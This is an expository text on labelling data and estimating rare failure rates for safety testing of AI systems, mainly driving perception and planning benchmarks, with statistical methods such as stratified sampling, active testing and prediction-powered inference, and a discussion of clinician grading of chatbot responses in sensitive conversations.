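With weak supervision, programmers write rules that assign labels automatically. Each rule may be wrong fairly often, but applying it to another million clips takes almost no extra work.

Stoler and colleagues used rules to label driving as safe, neutral or unsafe before they added their small collection of real crashes. Their software gives each road user a danger score for what actually happened and another for what would have happened if that person had kept the same speed and lane. It labels the behaviour safe if the actual score is lower than the other by more than a set threshold, unsafe if it is higher by more than that threshold, and neutral otherwise.

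This rule has a serious gap, because a driver who never sees the pedestrian behind the van carries on at the same speed, so the two scores are equal and the label is neutral. In the crashes that Stoler and colleagues labelled by hand, 83 of the 117 unsafe labels were for people who had done nothing to avoid the danger. They also set the threshold to make the three classes about equal in size, so roughly a third of the driving counts as unsafe however dangerous it actually was. Labels like these can help a model learn broad differences between behaviours, but they can't be used to count dangerous events.

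*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares established hand-written rules with models trained on labels. Both classified how critical a situation was for people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The rules had F1 scores between 0.09 and 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, a simple model, scored 0.68, and the best trained model scored 0.94. The comparison favours the trained models because they could learn the dataset's definition of criticality. Still, the rules' best score is too low for them to label critical cases without human review.

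### People correcting machine labels

One compromise is to have a model propose labels and people correct them. *LabelAny3D* (2026) describes a system that proposes three-dimensional boxes for objects in ordinary photographs. Annotators accepted 3,146 boxes (54 percent) unchanged, made minor corrections to 2,227 and rejected 466. The time saved could be less than 54 percent, because checking also takes time and the counts don't include objects for which the system proposed no box.

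People also tend to agree with a suggested label, so a person who checks a machine's label does not always give an independent opinion. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators classify the same objects with and without a suggested class. For kitchen items in COCO, the suggestion raised the share of annotators choosing that class by 17 percentage points. In street scenes, it raised the share by 6 points for Cityscapes and had no effect for KITTI.

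### How often people and machines are wrong

Earlier reviewers of safety research saw a dilemma in labelling, because people make mistakes and nobody has yet shown that automatic labellers are safe. Recent measurements make it possible to compare human and automatic labelling. Penquitt and colleagues had experts look for objects that labellers had missed in samples from four human-labelled datasets. The last column of the table comes from Griffin and colleagues' most reliable automatic labeller.

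| Dataset | Objects people missed | Objects people put in the wrong class | Human-labelled objects the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 18.6 percent | 1.4 percent | 11 percent |
| COCO | 13.1 percent | 3.9 percent | 33 percent |
| Cityscapes | 11.1 percent | 2.4 percent | not tested |
| KITTI | 41.5 percent | 3.4 percent | not tested |
| BDD | not tested | not tested | 75 percent |

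The columns for people and the model have different denominators. Human misses are a share of all the objects the experts could see, while the model's misses are a share of only the objects people had already labelled, which exclude many of the hardest ones. KITTI's figure is high partly because its makers deliberately left some regions unlabelled. Many of the missing objects are also small. Among objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear, the number missing from KITTI's labels was only 2.4 percent of the original labels.

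Boxes drawn by people can also be inaccurate. *Drones as Annotators* compared manual boxes with a vehicle's precisely known size and position. The manual boxes had an average precision of almost 100 under the lenient overlap standard but 68 under a strict one.

Extra annotators seem to help more with missed objects than with wrong classes. To build new labels, Penquitt and colleagues had annotators search each image three times, with the earlier marks visible. At least eleven people then chose a class for every object. The share of objects missed in COCO fell from 13.1 to 6.1 percent, but the share given the wrong class didn't fall in any dataset. If three people had each independently missed 13.1 percent of objects, all three would have missed only 0.2 percent. The comparison is rough because objects could also drop out at later stages, but it suggests that people tend to overlook the same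 small, hidden or crowded objects.

It is harder to tell whether people and machines make the same mistakes. Penquitt and colleagues ran Grounding DINO, a vision-language detector, over the original datasets and examined every box that matched no human label. These boxes overlapped with 98 to 100 percent of the human errors, but only 0.4 to 2 percent of them pointed to a real error. A reviewer using the detector to check human labels would therefore have to reject at least 49 boxes for every error found.

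When the researchers kept only the more confident boxes, 28 to 57 percent of them pointed to real errors, but they covered only 44 to 62 percent of the human errors. At a usable setting, then, the machine missed roughly half of the human errors. In COCO, if people miss 13.1 percent of objects and a machine misses half of those, both miss about 6.6 percent. If the machine missed 33 percent of objects whether or not people had found them, both would miss 4.3 percent. These figures come from different models and settings, so they can't prove that machines tend to miss the same objects as people. A direct test would compare one machine's miss rate on objects people found with its miss rate on objects they overlooked.

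### Spending human effort where mistakes do harm

A reasonable compromise is to use machine labels for ordinary data and have two people independently label each critical case, with an adjudicator to resolve disagreements. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) explains that risk is usually exposure multiplied by severity, but standard training gives every example equal weight. A developer can correct for this by giving severe cases more weight or including more of them. The same reasoning supports spending more on their labels.

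Using machine-drawn boxes for every image and human-drawn boxes only for the critical ones is also cheap. If one image in 3,000 is critical, a million images would include about 333 critical ones. Machine boxes for the whole million would cost about $4, and human boxes for the critical images about $500. Adding an expert judgement for each critical image, at $121 each, would bring the total to about $41,000. Paying one person to draw boxes on all the images would cost about $660,000.

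None of these trials compares the whole scheme with spending the same budget evenly across all the data, so the case for it depends on evidence about its parts. The human error rates give more reason to repeat the search for missed objects than to repeat votes on an object's class. The two annotators should therefore each search the whole image. The effect of suggestions is a reason to hide the machine's boxes and each other's marks from them until both have finished.

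The results for riders and motorcycles show that even ordinary-looking data can need human labels. A motorcyclist in normal traffic isn't a critical event, but a detector trained on thousands of images with unlabelled motorcyclists may not detect one in an emergency. Before relying on machine labels, a developer should check them separately for each class of vulnerable road user and pay for human labels for the classes that the machine labels poorly.

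The scheme's weakest point is deciding which cases are critical. If a model does this, any danger it misses goes into the ordinary pile and gets a machine label, which is likely to be wrong for the same reason. The remedy is to have people check a random sample of that pile. If they check 90,000 images and find no critical ones, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 30,000 are critical, about a tenth of the original rate. At $0.036 per image, the check would cost $3,240, more than six times the cost of the boxes for the critical images.

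## Labelling a test set when failures are rare

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 clips of recorded driving and can pay for 10,000 labels. Unknown to the developer, 400 of the clips are critical. Labelling 10,000 clips at random would find about four of them. If the developer instead runs a search that flags 1,000 clips, labelling all of those finds 300 critical ones for a tenth of the budget. The search is clearly the better way to collect training data.

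The developer then tests a pedestrian detector on the flagged clips, and it fails on nine. That is 0.9 percent of the flagged clips and 3 percent of the critical ones. Neither figure is the detector's failure rate in recorded driving, because the search picked the clips for being dangerous. The search also missed 100 critical clips, which are among the 999,000 that nobody has watched.

### Why hard examples give the wrong rate

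The examples a model is least sure of tend to be harder than average, so a test set made of them will probably overstate the model's error. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) add in *Active Testing* that the effect is stronger for overconfident models, so choosing examples this way can also distort a comparison between two models.

This bias does much less harm in training. Training loss understates the loss on new data because the model has been fitted to the training examples. Extra hard examples raise the loss, and Kossen and colleagues note that the two biases often partly cancel. A test has no such offset, because the model has not been fitted to the test examples.

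Some testers choose hard examples on purpose. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, define a good test set as one that tests a system on problematic inputs. They added such inputs to the test data for a stop-sign recogniser and a program that finds railway tracks in images. Measured performance fell for both, which they count as a success because it revealed weaknesses. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the score isn't an estimate of how often the system fails in use, just as it isn't with a simulator that searches for crashes.

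### Dividing by the chance of selection

A developer can keep the benefit of the search and still get an unbiased rate by recording how likely each clip was to be selected. Let N be the number of clips, let loss_i equal 1 if the detector fails on clip i and 0 if it doesn't, and let π_i be the chance of selecting that clip for labelling. Then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ loss_i / π_i

where the sum covers only the labelled clips. As in importance sampling, the selection chances cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every clip has a chance above zero. That rules out a test set consisting only of flagged clips.

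In the example, the developer labels all 1,000 flagged clips and uses the other 9,000 labels on a random sample of the unflagged ones. Each flagged clip is certain to be selected, so it counts once. Each unflagged clip has a 9,000 in 999,000 chance of selection, or 1 in 111, so each one in the sample counts as 111 clips. Statisticians call the two groups strata and the design stratified sampling.

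The 9,000 labels will include 0.9 missed critical clips on average. The chance of finding none is 41 percent, and the chance of finding exactly one is 37 percent. If the developer finds one, the estimate is 111 missed clips, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 620. Adding the 300 that the search found gives an estimated total of 411, with an interval from 303 to 920.

Suppose the detector also fails on that one clip, which is plausible if the search and the detector rely on similar software. The raw rate is then ten failures in 10,000 labelled clips, or one in a thousand, while the weighted estimate is 120 failures in a million (9 + 111). The detector therefore fails on an estimated 120 of 411 critical clips, or 29 percent, compared with 3 percent on the flagged clips alone. A single clip accounts for nearly all of that difference, and the interval for the number of failures runs from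 12 to about 630. Even so, reporting the wide interval is more honest than reporting the 3 percent.

Labelling more clips reduces the uncertainty slowly. The developer would have to label about 40,000 unflagged clips to expect four missed clips instead of 0.9, and the standard error would still be about half the estimate.

Dividing the pool into better strata helps more. Suppose the search gives each clip a score, and the 20,000 clips just below its threshold contain 60 of the 100 critical clips it missed. Neyman allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome within it. Here that gives about 1,340 labels to the near-threshold clips and 7,660 to the remaining 979,000. The standard error of the total falls from 105 clips to 77. Most of the labels still go to the stratum where critical clips are rarest, because each critical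 clip there has such a large weight.

### Active testing

Active testing gives every clip its own probability. A second model, called a surrogate, estimates how badly the model under test will do on each clip. A program draws a clip with a probability proportional to that estimate, a person labels it, and the developer can retrain the surrogate before the next draw. Since the pool shrinks as people label it, the weights need an adjustment, which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out. The clip drawn at step m gets the weight

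v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1)

Here M is the total number of labels and q_m is the probability with which the program drew that clip. The estimate is the average of v_m × loss over the M labels. If all remaining clips are equally likely to be drawn, every weight is 1. With a million clips and 10,000 labels, a clip that is 100 times as likely as average to be drawn first gets a weight of about 0.02, and one that is a thousandth as likely as average gets a weight of about 990.

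On standard image-recognition datasets, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing for the simpler tasks and about half as many for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The results depended heavily on the surrogate. Using a model's own uncertainty to choose clothing images did worse than random selection. On CIFAR-100, the model's own uncertainty understated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude. An ensemble of separately trained models caught most of those mistakes. Kossen and colleagues also gave every image a minimum chance of selection to keep the weights bounded.

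Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation the method needs by showing the surrogate a few labelled examples and then leaving it unchanged. Across four text-classification tasks, the estimate's squared error was a median of 32 percent lower than with random testing, which would need about 50 percent more labels to match it. But errors were common in these tasks, and even the rarest class, hate speech, made up 11 percent of its dataset.

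### What a validation set may tolerate

A validation set only has to rank versions of a model correctly. If one version fails on 9 of the 300 critical clips and another on 30, the developer has good reason to prefer the first, whatever the true failure rates are. The developer could hardly tell them apart with a random sample of 10,000 clips, only four of them critical. A validation set can therefore consist mostly of rare cases, and the developer can use it repeatedly and leave out the weights.

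The selection of clips shouldn't depend on one version's mistakes. If the developer collects clips on which the old version failed, almost any new version will look better. An enriched validation set can also rank versions wrongly when they differ mainly on clips the search doesn't find. Suppose one version fails on 9 flagged clips and another fails on 30. If the first also fails on an unflagged clip with a weight of 111 and the second doesn't, the weighted estimates are 120 and 30 failures, and the order reverses. Because the reversal depends on one clip, a developer might reasonably keep the first version and look for more clips of that kind.

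If a test set supports a safety case, the developer has to give every clip a known, nonzero chance of being selected and report the uncertainty about missed cases along with the result. The clips also have to be new, because the version with the best validation score got that score partly by luck.

### Adding machine labels

A machine can label all million clips for very little, but its average label is biased if it makes more mistakes in one direction than the other. Prediction-powered inference corrects the average with a small human-labelled sample. *PERRY* (2025) gives the standard formula:

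estimate = average machine label on all data + average of (human label − machine label) on the sample

Suppose the machine labels a clip critical whenever the search flags it. It labels 1,000 of the million clips critical, so the average machine label is 0.001. A random sample of 10,000 clips will contain about seven false alarms and one missed critical clip, so the human labels include six fewer critical clips than the machine labels, an average difference of −0.0006. The estimate is 0.001 − 0.0006 = 0.0004, or 400 critical clips in the million, which is correct.

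The corrected estimate is also less precise than one from human labels alone, because it depends on the random number of disagreements in the sample, about eight, instead of the random number of critical clips, about four. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes how to fix this by multiplying the machine labels by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ guarantees that the variance is no higher than with human labels alone. The best λ here is 0.3.

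| How the developer spends 10,000 labels | Critical clips labelled | Standard error of the total (truth: 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels only | 4 | 200 |
| Random sample and machine labels, λ = 1 | 4 | 283 |
| Random sample and machine labels, λ = 0.3 | 4 | 176 |
| All flagged clips and 9,000 unflagged | 301 | 105 |

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of labels saved is roughly R², the share of the variation in the human labels that the machine's labels explain. In the example, the machine finds three-quarters of the critical clips, but 70 percent of its flags are false alarms, so R² is only 0.225 and the method saves less than a quarter of the labels. A developer with a search of this quality does better to label everything it flags.

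The method becomes misleading when the sample contains no failures. With 1,000 random labels instead of 10,000, there is a 45 percent chance that human and machine agree on every clip. The correction is then zero, and the estimate stays at the machine's figure of 1,000, which is two and a half times the true number. The usual standard error is also zero, because it is calculated from the spread of the differences between human and machine labels. The machine's figure therefore appears to be exactly right, even though the sample probably contains no critical clips.

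A similar thing can happen after people have corrected all the flagged clips. If they then label 9,000 unflagged clips and find no critical ones, the formula gives 300 critical clips with zero error. By the rule of three, there could still be about 333 more.

The predictor should also be reasonably accurate and fitted on different labels from those used to correct it. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated a case with 200 labels and 2,000 machine predictions. A poor predictor made the interval 6 percent wider than using the labels alone. A predictor fitted on the same 200 labels gave intervals that looked good but contained the truth only 87.1 percent of the time, instead of 95 percent. Fitting the predictor on one part of the labels and correcting it with another raised this to 94 percent.

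Some researchers accept a little bias in return for less variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a language model's failure rate together with the error rates of its machine judge, and uses human labels to limit those error rates to a plausible range. A version that treats easy and hard cases separately reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30 percent compared with the best alternative. But if the labelled sample contains no failures, the range for the share of failures the judge catches comes entirely from the method's starting assumption. An equal-tailed range under that assumption would be 12.5 to 87.5 percent, which would exclude a judge that catches 90 percent of failures even though there is no evidence against it.

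*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines machine labels with active selection. With the same selection probabilities and the best weight λ on the correction from machine labels, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of active testing alone, where ρ is the correlation between that correction and the estimate from true labels. The gain was consistent in experiments on tabular data and images, but these experiments didn't focus on very rare outcomes.

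### Trials on rare outcomes

One of the eight datasets that Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) used in *Pro-Active Inference* contained 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. With each method, they selected 2.5 percent of the payments for labelling and calculated a 95 percent interval for the fraud rate, repeating this 1,000 times.

| Method | Intervals that contained the true rate |
|---|---|
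| Random selection, human labels only | 92.1 percent |
| Random selection and machine labels | 92.1 percent |
| Sequential active inference | 82.0 percent |
| Pro-active inference | 64.6 percent |
| Prediction-powered active testing | 63.4 percent |

A random sample of that size contains only five or six frauds, so even the simple methods fell slightly short. The three methods that used a model to guide selection did much worse. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause was the 39 frauds that the initial model had rated less than 1 percent likely. A run that labels none of them underestimates both the rate and the standard error, because it lacks the large corrections that would have revealed the uncertainty. They didn't test this explanation separately. On the seven other datasets, the intervals contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time, though pro-active inference needed more labels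 than random selection on two of them.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses weighting to estimate how often language models fail. It makes failures more common before sampling, then weights the results to correct for this. With 1,024 labels, its estimates tracked direct counts down to a few failures per 100,000 outputs. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most models. On more complex programming tasks, the method was unreliable when the amplified failures covered few of the ways the original model failed. Some estimates were far too low, and others were far too high because one rare failure appeared once and dominated the result, like the single unflagged clip in the example.

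*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports standard errors of about 1 percent of the estimate for models that fail on 0.01 to 0.1 percent of school mathematics problems. Plain sampling would need around 100 million attempts to reach that precision at the lowest rate. The problems come from templates with many possible values, and the failures cluster in a small set of inputs that the sampling program can learn to find. The templates also supply the correct answers, so the method saves on running the model, and nobody has to pay for labels. Driving clips have no such templates to search for failures and no ready-made labels.

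Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which selects items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. In three policy areas, using the score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

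Their simulation also shows that relying too much on the score can widen the interval. Multiplying by the score narrowed the interval by about 46 percent, and squaring the score first narrowed it by about a further 15 percent. Raising the score to the fourth power, however, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few low-scoring violations then had very large weights. When the researchers made the score much less accurate, the estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the truth on average, but the interval widened by 63 percent.

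### When wrong labels outnumber failures

These calculations assume that the human labels are correct. In the example, the detector fails on 10 of the 10,000 labelled clips. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, about 100 of the 9,990 correct outputs will also look like failures, so the developer will see roughly 110 failures, most of them spurious. One percent is optimistic, because labellers of driving images often miss objects.

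Weighting makes this worse. About 90 of the spurious failures are in the unflagged sample, where each counts as 111 clips. Together they add about 10,000 to an estimate that should be 120 failures. In a milder case from Dobi and colleagues, one item in a thousand breaks the rules, and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of the detected violations false.

The natural response is to have an expert re-check the apparent failures, which is cheap because there are only about 110. For a task with two possible answers, let p be the true failure rate, a the chance that a wrong label makes a correct output look like a failure, and b the chance that a wrong label makes a failure look correct. Then

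apparent failure rate = (1 − p) × a + p × (1 − b)

A perfect re-check removes the first term and leaves p × (1 − b). If a and b are both 1 percent, the developer keeps 9.9 of the 10 failures on average, so the re-check solves almost all of the problem.

But b is likely to be much larger than a, because people and detectors tend to overlook the same small or hidden pedestrians. Suppose annotators miss half of the pedestrians that the detector misses. Then five of the ten failures look like successes, since neither the annotator nor the detector marked a pedestrian, and nobody re-checks them. If the detector under test had also produced the labels, b would be 100 percent and the apparent failure rate would be zero.

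To find the hidden failures, someone has to re-check cases where the label and the detector agree. A random 1,000 of the roughly 9,900 agreements would have only about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the five. It is more efficient to have a second person label all the flagged clips, without seeing the first label or the detector's output, because those clips contain nine of the ten failures. The unflagged sample remains a weak point because a single hidden failure in it would lower the estimate by 111.

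Re-checking can also bias a comparison between two versions of a system. If experts re-check only the new version's apparent failures, they remove its spurious failures but not the old version's. They should re-check every clip on which either version appears to fail.

Another approach is to subtract the expected errors. Dobi and colleagues use a formula from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

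true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of negatives that the labels wrongly call positive, and r is the share of positives that they catch. In the example, where the measured rate is 1.098 percent, f is 1 percent and r is 99 percent, the formula returns the correct 0.1 percent. If the developer mistakenly puts f at 1.1 percent, the result falls slightly below zero, and at 0.9 percent it doubles. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 expert-checked negatives, as many labels as the whole test. The formula is more useful when false positives are few compared with real ones. Pinterest applies it when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, and sends the most influential positives to experts when the figure jumps unexpectedly.

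Active testing is especially vulnerable to wrong labels, because it looks for examples on which the model and the expected answer differ. Berrada and colleagues reported one clear failure, on a collection of film reviews. Of the 45 examples with the highest loss, 75 percent had the wrong label. Removing the 136 examples above a lower loss threshold solved the problem, but only 67 percent of those were mislabelled, so this also removed about 45 apparently genuine model errors. For a safety test, someone would have to correct the labels instead of deleting the examples.

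### When experts disagree

Sometimes careful experts disagree and no re-check can settle who is right, as can happen when they grade ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. The table shows estimates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), with the results of a comparison in which clinicians graded a new version of GPT-5 against the older GPT-4o.

| Possible signs in the conversation | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | Responses graded | Fall in undesired responses |
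|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01 percent | 0.07 percent | 677 | 39 percent |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05 percent | 0.15 percent | 630 | 52 percent |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.03 percent | 0.15 percent | 507 | 42 percent |

About one in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis or mania, so collecting 677 such messages by random sampling would mean reading nearly seven million. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad responses, and says the error rates on these are "not representative of average production traffic". So the new model's 92 percent compliance on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations doesn't mean that 8 percent of real ones go wrong.

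The weakness described above affects OpenAI's estimates of how common these conversations are. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 as showing psychosis or mania, its false detections alone would equal OpenAI's estimated total. The company warns that its figures may change materially.

More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work by writing ideal responses, analysing the model's answers or rating them. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded about 1,800 responses as desirable or undesirable, and they agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

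Suppose each response has a correct grade and each clinician independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two clinicians then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so agreement of 71 to 77 percent implies that e is between 13 and 18 percent. Errors of that size would make single grades useless for measuring a rare failure. They matter less when comparing two models on difficult cases. With e at 15 percent, a true fall in undesired responses from 20 to 10 percent would be measured as a fall from 29 to 22 percent. Random grading errors would therefore have made OpenAI's improvement look smaller than it was. Systematic errors could have the opposite effect, for instance if the clinicians could tell which model wrote a response. OpenAI doesn't say whether they could.

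Under the same assumption, a majority vote of three would reduce the error from 15 to about 6 percent. But voting helps only if the disagreements come from mistakes. If half the profession would urge a user to call a crisis line at once and the other half would first ask more questions, extra votes measure that split more precisely but don't bring anyone closer to a correct label.

The developer can instead keep every grade and report a range. Suppose two clinicians grade 100 responses. They both reject 8 and disagree on another 26. The failure rate is 8 percent if a failure requires both clinicians to reject the response and 34 percent if one rejection is enough. An improvement that appears under both definitions is more convincing than one that depends on how the developer broke the ties. If a response could contribute to a death and only one clinician rejected it, it would be prudent to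 have an adjudicator examine it.

The same method works for the pedestrian behind the van. If one annotator says she became visible in frame 12 and another says frame 20, their labels are 0.8 seconds apart at ten frames a second. A car at 40 km/h travels about nine metres in that time. The developer can calculate a braking deadline from each frame. A car that meets the earlier deadline passes, one that misses the later deadline fails, and the developer counts cases in between separately as disputed.

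*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) reports newer results on dangers that become clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the 50 percent could be a rise from 60 to 90 percent or from 20 to 30. It also gives no new figures for how common such conversations are or how often clinicians agree, so its October 2025 figures are still the latest on both.

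Other researchers want common definitions. In an August 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, summarised by the medical news service epocrates, McBain and colleagues propose reporting crisis conversations, requests for clinical help and general emotional use separately. Until companies share such definitions, a difference between two companies' rates could come from their users, their classifiers or where each sets the threshold for a crisis.

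## Edge-case benchmarks: what they measured and what they trade away

A labelled test set becomes a benchmark when its makers publish it with a scoring rule, so that many teams can compare systems on the same cases. The makers face trade-offs in deciding how hard the cases should be, how much to spend on labelling each one, which labels to hide, whether the scene should respond to the system, and which hazards to include.

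Early benchmarks for road hazards tested only whether a system noticed an object. For Lost and Found, released in 2016, Pinggera and colleagues filmed small obstacles on roads, such as crates and toys. CODA, released in 2022, contains 1,500 scenes from three existing driving datasets and covers more than 30 categories of object. Ordinary detectors found few of its unusual objects. Researchers still use such datasets to test perception, but to test a whole driving system they now mostly use benchmarks that score the path it plans.

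| Benchmark | Size | What people or machines labelled | What the system has to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (2016) | 112 video sequences | Obstacles on the road | Location of obstacles |
| CODA (2022) | 1,500 scenes | Boxes around unusual objects | Boxes |
| WOD-E2E (2025) | 4,021 clips of 20 seconds | Three rated paths at a critical moment | Path for the next 5 seconds |
| nuReasoning (2026) | 20,000 clips of 20 seconds | Objects, decisions and the risk of alternatives | Path, or answers to questions |
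| KITScenes LongTail (2026) | 1,000 clips of 9 seconds | Three reference paths, an instruction and written reasoning | Path, with or without an explanation |

### Scoring a path in an emergency

The traditional score for a planned path is its average distance from the path the recorded car took. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead. The recorded car brakes at once, at 6 metres per second squared, and stops after 10.3 metres. One planner brakes 0.3 seconds later and needs 13.6 metres to stop, so it hits her. Another steers around her through an empty lane without slowing down.

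Over five seconds, the plan that hits the person is on average 2.6 metres from the recorded path, compared with nearly 19 metres for the plan that avoids her. A metric based only on distance would therefore score the collision about seven times better. Leading planners on WOD-E2E have average errors of about 2.7 metres, so an error of that size is little evidence of whether the car would have stopped in time.

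Xu and colleagues had people rate several possible responses to each critical moment. A model generates up to 64 paths, and software narrows them to a varied selection, usually of fewer than 12. Labellers choose three, including at least one that is appropriate, and score each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when faults combine.

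A planner's path then gets a score based on the rated paths near it:

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the rating of a path, and d is the planner's distance from that path divided by a tolerance, measured along the road or sideways, whichever gives the larger value. For a car starting at 40 km/h, the tolerance is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. The planner's score is the highest it gets against any of the three paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

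If the raters included the path around the pedestrian and approved of it, the planner that steers scores well, as it should. But the planner that brakes late and hits the pedestrian also gets 10 if the raters gave the recorded path 10, because it ends up 3.3 metres beyond the recorded car at both times, which is within the tolerance. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page with the contest rules, explains that the tolerance along the road is wide because cameras measure depth imprecisely. The minimum score of 4 also means that a plan that copies a path rated 0 gets the same score as a harmless plan that nobody rated.

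In a supplement, Xu and colleagues checked the ratings in a simulator in which other road users react. The best path by rater score matched the best path by the simulator's measures of collisions, progress and road-keeping 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for distance. This is good evidence for the raters' judgement, but the simulated car followed the rated paths, so the check provides little evidence about plans that fall a few metres to one side of them or beyond them.

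*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports the best published result on the hidden test set, using a method that adjusts how strongly a driving model's written reasoning influences its path. The other scores below come from *DriveMA* (2026) and *GGDriver* (2026), which describes a planner that looks closely at the parts of the image its path would cross.

| System | Rater score on the hidden test |
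|---|---|
| *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (October 2026) | 8.135 |
| *GGDriver* (November 2026) | 8.110 |
| *DriveMA*, larger version (May 2026) | 8.079 |
| RAP, two models combined | 8.043 |
| Poutine | 7.986 |
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.543 |

On a subset of especially challenging scenes, the smaller version of *DriveMA* scored 7.251, compared with 8.060 overall.

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed people a planner's path next to the recorded one and asked whether the planner had added a threat. Even among the paths with the highest rater scores, 40 percent added one. Overall, their reconstruction of Poutine added a threat in 65 percent of scenes, and RAP did so in 51 percent.

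Those percentages overstate the danger, because about half of the threats concern low-quality driving in general. Threats of collision appeared in 17 percent of Poutine's paths and 9 percent of RAP's, which is still a lot for planners that score around 8 out of 10.

### More cases or deeper labels

Sun and colleagues used 32 types of threat and several annotators per scene, but their test has only 151 scenes. They started with the validation set and removed scenes with an obviously uncertain future, a recorded driver who carried on at the same speed, or camera data too inaccurate for drawing a path on the image. Three of the annotators were researchers on the project, and they agreed with one another 79 percent of the time. Outside annotators were less consistent because they found it hard to picture the car's motion from a path drawn on an image. RAP avoided adding a threat in 49 percent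 of scenes and the team's own planner did so in 47 percent. The difference is about three scenes, so a benchmark of this size can't rank two good planners, though it can expose a common fault.

Huang and colleagues prioritised size in their nuReasoning dataset, which has 17,000 clips for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 in a private test set. The clips total about 105 hours and come from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. Work zones make up a large share. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted explanations of what the car did and labelled alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Before any corrections, reviewers agreed with 85 percent of the explanations and 76 percent of the labels.

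Gemini drafted those labels with information about what the car did next. Without that information, it correctly answered 38 percent of the test questions about alternative actions. A much smaller model trained on the dataset got 83 percent right. That gain probably reflects both skill and familiarity with how answers in the dataset are worded and graded.

The planning score in nuReasoning multiplies a collision score by a score for staying on the road, then by a weighted average of progress, comfort and resemblance to the recorded driver. A smooth ride therefore can't make up for a collision. But resemblance has half the weight in the average, so a safe plan can still lose some points for differing from the recorded drive, as it would if it were scored by its distance from that drive.

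Adding the reasoning labels to training raised a planner's overall score from 64.98 to 73.09. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 94.87 to 96.25, equivalent to about 14 of the 1,000 test clips, which could be luck. Most of the overall improvement came from staying on the road and driving more like the recorded driver.

### Explanations that don't match the driving

KITScenes LongTail is smaller, but its richer labels showed that models' planned paths do not yet follow their written reasoning, a fault that a path score can't show. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) recorded its clips in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, they tested ten models that write down their reasoning before planning a path. A small classifier extracted the steering and acceleration described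 in each explanation, and the researchers compared these with the planned path.

What a model wrote agreed completely with the driving it planned in only 3 to 50 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. For example, a model might write that the lane ahead is closed and that it will slow down and steer left, then plan to continue straight at the same speed.

Wagner and colleagues then used a simple model of a car's motion to carry out the written actions. This improved the planning score for eight of the ten models. The researchers take this as evidence that the models' reasoning is usually right and that the error arises in turning words into a path. But the comparison favours the written actions, because the researchers had tuned the motion model on KITScenes, while the driving models had never trained on it.

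The exceptions were two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo. Alpamayo 2 was the best planner in the test, yet its paths fully matched its explanations in only 14 percent of scenarios. When the two disagreed, the path was more often the better one. Removing the reasoning barely changed the results of any of the four models tested this way.

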